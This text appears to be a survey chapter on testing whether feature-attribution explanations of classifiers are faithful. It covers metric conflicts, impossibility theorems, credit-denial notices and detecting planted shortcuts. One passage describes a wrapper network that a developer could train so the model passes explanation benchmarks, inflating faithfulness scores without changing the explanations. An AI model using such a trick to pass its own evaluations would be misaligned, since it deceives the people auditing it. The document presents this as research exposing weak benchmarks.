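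One test of STRIPE-X used the language model Llama 3, which had to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and select the words behind its judgement. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The instructions told the model to include every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determined whether that adjective applied to the film or the day. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that any non-encoding explanation would reach.

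STRIPE-X relies on estimated probabilities, so errors in the estimates can change its result. Azzolin and colleagues add that it does not transfer easily to graph tasks such as counting, because its evaluator has to learn from randomly reduced inputs and removing random nodes can change the correct answer. The score measures whether an explanation encodes the labels in the data, so an auditor of a particular model has to replace those labels with the model's predictions.

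### Higher scores for the same explanations

A developer can also raise the scores and leave the explanations as they are. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, do this by placing a wrapper around a text classifier. The wrapper contains a second network trained to recognise whether an input is a complete text, the explanation words alone, or a text without those words. It handles each kind differently:

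- For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For the explanation words alone, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a text without the explanation words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

For movie reviews, each explanation was the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores. The wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights, from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. Random words with the wrapper scored well above LIME without it. The wrapper did not change the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews.

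Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score:

$$[s(x) - s(x \setminus r)] - [s(x) - s(r)] = s(r) - s(x \setminus r)$$

This cannot exceed 1. Averaged over four kinds of explanation, it rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on movie reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on yes-or-no questions.

These scores accurately measure the wrapped model, whose confidence collapses when the words are missing. But the collapse comes from a rule that applies only to altered texts, so it is not evidence of how the model classifies complete ones. The wrapper is a deliberate version of the distribution-shift problem. It also makes a high score weak evidence when the developer reporting it could have trained the model to pass the test.

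Hsia and colleagues also found a way to get high scores from EVAL-X. They took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5%. These words predict the label, so EVAL-X correctly measured what it was designed to measure. It could not show whether the classifier had used the words, because Hsia and colleagues chose them without examining how the classifier reached its prediction.

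### The same prediction by a different route

In these examples, the selector or the wrapper is misleading. An ordinary image classifier can also respond misleadingly to altered images, as it did with the heatmaps that Zhang and McMillan optimised for insertion alone. They use the term "rerouting" for the classifier's switch to a different internal computation pathway.

To detect it, they examine the classifier's channels, internal units that each respond to a particular kind of visual feature:

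1. Start with the original image and switch off the channel whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability most.
2. Repeat until the probability has fallen below half its original value.
3. Run the insertion test again with all these channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion area by the normal one. The result, $\rho$, is the share of the score that survives.

A high $\rho$ means the insertion score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Zhang and McMillan add a constraint called ClipGrad to the optimisation to prevent rerouting.

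| Heatmap | Insertion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | $\rho$, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for insertion alone | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimised with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |

For heatmaps optimised without the constraint, about 80% of the score remained, roughly twice as much as for the others. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score for every method, so the losses in the table come from switching off those particular channels, not just from damaging the network.

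A second check began with a completely black image. The unconstrained optimisation could alter it so that the classifier predicted a requested class in 95% of cases for VGG16 and 97% for ResNet50. The black image contained no evidence for any class, so the pattern of alterations must have supplied it. ClipGrad, which discards any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image, reduced the success rate to 0.1% for both networks.

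The insertion test correctly showed that the chosen pixels restored the prediction with the filler it used, but it is a mistake to infer that the classifier used those pixels in the same way on the original photograph. Detecting a difference requires access to the model's internals, although the deletion test gave some warning. The unconstrained heatmaps had the worst deletion areas in the comparison, 0.185 on VGG16 and 0.207 on ResNet50.

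There is no value of $\rho$ above which an explanation counts as unfaithful. Altering an image always changes the internal computation to some extent, and even established methods such as Grad-CAM keep around 40% of their score. Switching off channels can also put a network into an unnatural state. For a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, and the unconstrained heatmaps had a $\rho$ of 0.453, slightly below two established methods at 0.462 and 0.467. The black-image check still clearly separated heatmaps optimised without ClipGrad, which had a success rate of 99.5%, from those optimised with it, which had a success rate of 0.1%. All these experiments used simple fillers such as black, blur or a flat colour, and Zhang and McMillan suggest that more realistic fillers may leave less room for rerouting.

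## Why faithfulness tests disagree

The heatmaps that Zhang and McMillan optimised for insertion alone did best on insertion and worst on deletion. Such conflicts between tests are common for both graphs and images. Shanklin and colleagues examine what causes them and how a developer or auditor can choose between conflicting tests.

### Three choices in every test

In their account, anyone who designs a faithfulness test makes three choices:

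1. Which altered inputs $x'$ to compare with the original input $x$, such as a text without the highlighted words.
2. Which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in the score.
3. How to combine the results of many comparisons, usually by averaging them.

For an explanation $e$, this gives

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu}\big[\ell(s(x), s(x'))\big],$$

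where $\nu$ is the distribution of altered inputs, $\ell$ turns each pair of scores into a mark for or against the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the marks. The explanation can affect $\nu$, $\ell$ or both. Tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, do not fit this form. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in it and sort them into three families.

In the correspondence family, the attributed values should predict how the score changes. One example is infidelity, which subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the predicted change with the actual one:

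$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. If $I$ switches a single feature from 1 to 0, $\phi^\top I$ is that feature's attributed value, which should equal the drop in the score.

In the dependence family of tests, disturbing the explanation subset should change the score. This family includes comprehensiveness, $s(x) - s(x \setminus r)$, the deletion curve, and the prediction gap on important features. The prediction gap uses the absolute change, so a rise in the score counts as much as a fall.

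Tests in the retained-support family check whether the explanation subset supports the score by itself, or whether the score stays the same when everything outside the subset changes. Examples are the insertion curve and sufficiency, $s(x) - s(r)$.

Most metrics in the last two families use only the order of the attributed values. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two attributions for the same three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both produce the same deletion curve, although only the second makes the last feature far more important. Their infidelity scores would generally differ.

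### One model, three verdicts

Shanklin and colleagues construct a small model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanation. It has four on/off features, all of them on in the input to be explained. Removing a feature switches it off. With their scores rescaled to probabilities, the model gives these outputs:

| Features present | Probability |
|---|---|
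| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.90 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 2, 3 | 0.35 |
| 3, 4 | 0.30 |
| 1, 4 | 0.25 |

Infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time. The other two metrics use the two features with the highest values.

| Explanation | Values for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
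|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2, 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3, 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Explanation A gives the exact drop for each single removal, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features gives a probability of just 0.05, the worst result for sufficiency. C does best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other. Removing one of them lowers the probability by at most 0.10, while removing both lowers it by 0.95.

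Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not especially odd. A tester can also reverse a single metric's result by changing only which inputs are altered. If the infidelity test removed only features 3 and 4, together, A would predict a drop of 0.15 and C a drop of 0.35. The actual drop is 0.95, so C would now have the lowest infidelity of the three and A the highest.

### An incomplete requirement

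Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because explanations come without a stated claim. A set of highlighted words could be meant as necessary for the prediction or as sufficient for it. A list of values could predict the effect of changing each feature, or only rank the features. We can judge an explanation's accuracy only after settling what the claim is, which altered inputs it covers, and how strictly it must hold. They call faithfulness incompletely specified because the general requirement leaves all this open. On this view, A can be right about single removals and C about which pair matters most.

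They weigh this account against two others. One is that people hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. For example, someone might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through the highlighted part. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share one standard, because each judges an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

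This reply is weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only tests of a fixed model's responses. It excludes Zhang and McMillan's check for rerouting, which switches off channels inside the network. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tests their framework admits, so there could still be a real dispute about concepts in other kinds of tests.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) raises another such dispute by objecting that many attribution methods, and tests such as pixel flipping, give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, a second records only the noise, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the signal, but changing it alters the model's output. A removal test correctly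 shows that the model uses it. Someone who wants explanations to identify features related to the target would call that result a mistake. This disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe the model or the data, so choosing different altered inputs would not settle it.

### How much is measurement error?

The other rival explanation, that the tests are noisy measures of one quantity, cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the metrics disagree even in the four-feature model, where every score is exact. Studies of real networks find some disagreement that comes from noise and some that does not.

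Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the best method was either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. The margins of error on the averages were very narrow, so chance does not explain the reversal.

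Part of the disagreement has been traced to the design of the tests. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. SHAP and the gradient method give some pixels negative values, so a test that removes the least relevant pixels first starts with those.

Results for individual images were much less stable than the averages. To measure this, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic from psychological testing and treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha is

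$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence that its heatmap for the next image will be the best available.

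Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one task. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to eight datasets and many more metrics. Most metrics were again only weakly correlated. Versions of the same metric with different fillers were usually more strongly correlated. On ImageNet, the correlations between three versions of the deletion test were between 0.75 and 0.87. This pattern fits the view that the metrics test different claims. Correlations of that size still allow the filler to change which method ranks first, as *Back to the Baseline* found. Gevaert and colleagues also found that the two orders of removal gave largely redundant information, so the reversal on CIFAR-10 may not be typical.

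Some of the disagreement came from noise. One metric, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drops in the model's score with the sums of those pixels' attributions. A large photograph has so many possible sets that the usual 100 are a poor sample. Removing whole segments of the image instead gave a much clearer signal, but it also changed the comparison.

Results also varied by dataset. On most metrics, DeepSHAP, a fast way to approximate Shapley values, beat the method it builds on, which needs less compute, for about 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but it did worse for most handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests for each use. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. Averaging the metrics would hide which claim an explanation had failed to support.

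### Logic traps

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, draw a more sceptical conclusion. They describe three mistakes in how researchers evaluate attributions:

- Treating human explanations as the right answer. They trained a model to answer questions about a document, then deleted the questions. It kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, so a faithful explanation of this model might look wrong to a person.
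- Treating one attribution method as the standard for another. Deleting a word and recording the drop in the score is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out. A deletion test may therefore favour methods that resemble leave-one-out.
- Treating unstable attributions as unreliable. If two similar texts get the same prediction but different attributions, the model may have reached the prediction in different ways. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that sees only the words a selector passes to it. By replacing up to 10% of the words with similar ones, they could make the selector choose an entirely different set for 31.8% of film-review sentences without changing the prediction.

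A comparison of three methods on film-review sentences demonstrates the second mistake. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives. HEDGE scores a group of words by keeping it and replacing the others with a padding marker. Higher values are better in every row.

| Change made by the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
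| Replace unimportant words with padding | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Each method did best on the test most like its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare attribution methods, because no one can show that any particular way of changing the text is the faithful one.

Leave-one-out should do well when an explanation is meant to show which words would lower the score if deleted, because deleting them tests that claim directly. HEDGE won only when the test kept the important words instead of removing them, which tests a different claim. The comparison becomes unfair when researchers choose the test after seeing which one favours their method, or present the winner as the most faithful method in general.

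### Credit denials

The purpose of an explanation can settle some of the choices in advance. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that lenders in the United States must send to people they refuse credit, which have to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. A lender would therefore break the rules by giving a plausible reason that the model did not use. The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

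Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision:

1. Group related features into factors, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the predicted risk, using the reference values for absent factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

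The law and the notice's purpose both help in choosing a reference. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. One of the regulator's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, which also shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. With that profile, a notice could list a factor on which the applicant already did well enough for approval.

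The setting does not determine how to treat factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

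Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would miss redundant factors, such as two that each trigger the same penalty. The rules do not determine which ranking to use, because they do not require lenders to describe how a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to argue that dividing joint effects among the factors serves applicants better than identifying the most useful correction.

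### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

An applicant who reads such a notice may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some of the most popular attributions cannot reliably answer such questions. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$. A developer who checks whether a medical model responds to a watermark on an X-ray is asking the same question.

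The theorems apply to attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline $\mu$, which may be a single reference input or a whole dataset:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

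The proof also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some weight outside the range under study. This is usually true because a baseline such as a black image is far from the input. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

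Under these assumptions, any attributed value is compatible with any behaviour inside the range. For example, two models might each have one feature, with an input of $x = 1$, a baseline of 0 and a range from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model's output rises from 0.3 at the baseline to 0.8 at $x = 0.9$ and then stays flat. The second model's output rises from 0.3 to 0.9 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls to 0.7 at $x = 1.1$. Both output 0.8 at $x = 1$, so completeness gives the feature a value of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ in both. Near the input, however, raising the feature has no effect in the first model and lowers the output in the second. The attribution measures the total change in output between the baseline and the input, but the user asked only about changes near the input.

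Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in the language of statistical tests. Suppose the user follows some rule for deciding from the attribution whether the model is sensitive to the feature. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly recognising an insensitive model, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of correctly recognising a sensitive one. For every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

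A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

These guarantees cover every model in the class, including models that training might never produce. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, while people usually read a heatmap by regions.

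The theorem also does not cover a change that takes a feature to a single baseline value, because the baseline would then lie inside the range. It therefore does not directly count against a removal test that uses the same baseline. But it shows that the zero for honours status in the student example was not an isolated case, because a SHAP value of zero is compatible with any response to nearby changes in the feature.

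The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they depend only on the model's behaviour at the input. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, but nobody can tell how small without knowing more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. It proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slope and curvature are known to be small. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

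Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, the tester can try random values within the range and see whether the output changes by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, $n$ queries detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

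$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never give a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to pass 90%.

That figure is for searching every combination of pixel values. A tester who only wants to know what happens when the watermark is removed needs one edited image per X-ray, plus control edits to check that the filler did not cause the change.

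## Finding shortcuts with attributions

Attributions are supposed to help developers find shortcuts they don't already suspect. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark in X-rays can test this without a heatmap, by editing the watermark out and seeing whether the prediction changes. To measure how well attributions reveal shortcuts, researchers plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution highlights it.

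### Animals on planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. When they showed it the backgrounds alone, it still predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time.

They then compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, perhaps because they concentrate importance on a few pixels. They also compared each heatmap with the same method's map of the background without an animal. Similarity was at least 0.78 for every method, but a method that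 only traced edges could also score well, because the background has the same edges with or without the animal.

In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a classifier that relied on a planted cue and 4 for a normal one. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the classifier with the planted cue highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

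The ideal map is correct only if the network did not use the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone. Either cue was enough, as in the OR function, so a heatmap that highlighted the dog was not necessarily wrong.

### Making sure the model uses the cue

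Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original content of the images useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise switch it. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels have nothing to do with the birds.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a classifier. Without the cue, its expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of $r$ and $1-r$, so higher accuracy must come from the cue.

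If $F$ is the region that the cue can alter, the attribution should fall almost entirely within it. The measure is

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}.$$

The region has to include every place where a cue could have appeared. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because it has no watermark at the top.

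Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 classifiers with five kinds of cue: watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. On these, SHAP did best of the five attribution methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the right region. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Some attribution outside the region may be correct, because features there can affect a highly accurate model's score without changing the class it predicts. The results varied greatly with the kind of cue, which makes it hard to trust a heatmap when the cue is unknown.

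As a classifier improved during training, it must have relied more on the cue. SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose too, but the trend was weak or noisy for other methods and cues. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although people need more help finding the faint ones.

The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier with an attention mechanism reached over 97% accuracy, which was only possible by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that select a rationale and predict from it did much better, and nearly all of them picked out the articles. When only half of each review had informative articles, though, these models sometimes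 selected the uninformative ones too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any audit, which involves training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the chosen attribution method finds it.

### Suspected and unknown cues in medical images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

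They checked each model's reliance on a cue without using attributions. Let $x^{+c}$ be the input $x$ with the cue added, and let $j$ be the class that the cue accompanied in training. The spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big),$$

the share of other predictions that switch to $j$ when the cue is added. They called a model "spurious" if this exceeded 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it stayed below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

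The table gives the structural similarity between heatmaps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity should be high for models that rely on the tag and low for models that ignore it.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
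| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. For dogs, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better when the model did not rely on the tag. Stripes gave similar results, and no method reliably revealed the blur.

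A developer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on untagged images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. On the researchers' scale, the lower values mean weak similarity, so those methods' maps did differ. But a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, and a difference between two maps would not show that a tag caused it.

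In another part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers. Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, the median rating of the model that relied on spurious cues was 3 out of 5 with any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, it was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user names in advance.

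Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the user already suspects it. But such a user could also add the cue to some images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to establish which models relied on it.

### A newer test with watermarks

These experiments used small convolutional networks and ResNets, which are old designs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, repeated the watermark test with newly trained convolutional networks, so their study updates the evidence without extending it to current large models. They trained classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs in three settings:

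- **Confounded:** 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of each class had it.
- **No watermark:** the training images had none.

The models in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on test images similar to the training images, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Models trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both test sets.

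Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, using five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector and highlighted the watermark even for models that had never seen one in training.

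Some of this highlighting may not be an error. A watermark can affect the predictions of a model that has never seen one, and the AUROC of such models fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the confounded set. Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of the attributions, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against a class. Even so, a developer could not have used these maps to tell which models had learned the shortcut. The heatmap of the horse photograph might likewise have highlighted the copyright tag regardless of what the classifier had learned.

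### Cues that a heatmap cannot show

A heatmap can show where a cue is but not what it is. Blur, for example, is a relation among many neighbouring pixels, spread over the whole background. If a heatmap highlights the background, the viewer cannot tell whether the model responds to the objects there or to their blur. If the importance is spread thinly over the background, no region stands out. Many attribution methods also tend to highlight edges, which blurring removes. Changes in hue or brightness cause similar difficulties.

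Attributions have even more trouble showing when a model relies on a cue's absence. In the confounded setting of Clark and colleagues, the absence of a watermark was evidence for "cat", but on images without a watermark, attributions gave only about average importance to the area where it would have appeared. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that saliency maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They point out that methods like LIME can hide an existing watermark but cannot easily add a missing one.

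In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show how this can mislead someone investigating a wrong prediction. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. On test images without the square, the model often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which doesn't show that the missing square caused the error.

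Their method looks for the cause in the training images instead. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to the model's weights. The influence of a training example on a test example is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{g(z_{\text{train}}) \cdot g(z_{\text{test}})}{\|g(z_{\text{train}})\| \, \|g(z_{\text{test}})\|}$$

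If $I$ is positive, a small training step on the first example should also reduce the loss on the second. The method then computes how $I$ changes with each pixel of the training image to produce a heatmap. For the mistaken sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

A poor method might also highlight a red square just because it is conspicuous. Bacha and George partly address this by varying the share of training images that had the square. The more the model relied on the square, the more importance the method gave it. In another test on CIFAR-10, they kept only the most influential 10% of a training image's pixels and took one training step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels. The method requires access to the training data and the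 model's gradients, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Sufficient input subsets

Another approach is to search for small subsets that are sufficient in the baseline sense. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call these sufficient input subsets. Their procedure requires a threshold $\tau$ that the score must reach, and it replaces removed parts with their average value in the data:

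1. Remove the part whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Start from an empty input and restore the parts in reverse order until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored parts are one sufficient input subset.
3. Set this subset aside and repeat both steps on the remaining parts. Stop when these no longer reach $\tau$ together.

Step 1 continues to the end, even after the score falls below $\tau$, because the score may recover later and yield a smaller subset. The procedure guarantees that the score falls below $\tau$ when any single part is dropped from a subset, and also when all the subsets are removed together. The collection therefore passes both kinds of removal test, though only for this replacement value.

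A high threshold $\tau$ can hide a shortcut. In the earlier four-part example, the score is 0.1, plus 0.5 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present. With $\tau = 0.6$, the procedure returns {A} and {B}. If A is a horse and B is a copyright tag, the user sees both the sound reason and the shortcut. With $\tau = 0.9$, the procedure returns either {A, C} or {B, C}, depending on how it breaks the tie between A and B. The remaining parts then score only 0.6, so the search stops and the user sees only one of the two cues.

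### Overinterpretation

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to image classifiers and found subsets of pixels that looked meaningless. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image's pixels was enough, on average, for a prediction with 99% confidence. For ImageNet, the paper used a faster version that removes many pixels at a time, guided by gradients. An Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the main object. For example, the subset for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and the one for a giant panda included bamboo.

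They call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model finds strong evidence for a class in a region without meaningful content. To measure it, they kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest in step 1 and set the rest to zero. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
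| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who saw the selected pixels for 100 of the images identified only 19.2% correctly.

One objection is that a model trained for accuracy should use these patterns if they predict the label on new images, because they are then valid signal in the dataset. Carter and colleagues agree that the patterns are valid, citing the retrained network's 95.0% accuracy, but think this makes the problem harder to notice because test accuracy cannot reveal it. Bamboo is good evidence for pandas in ImageNet but would mislead a model that had to find pandas in zoos. Whether a valid pattern is a shortcut therefore depends on where people will use the model.

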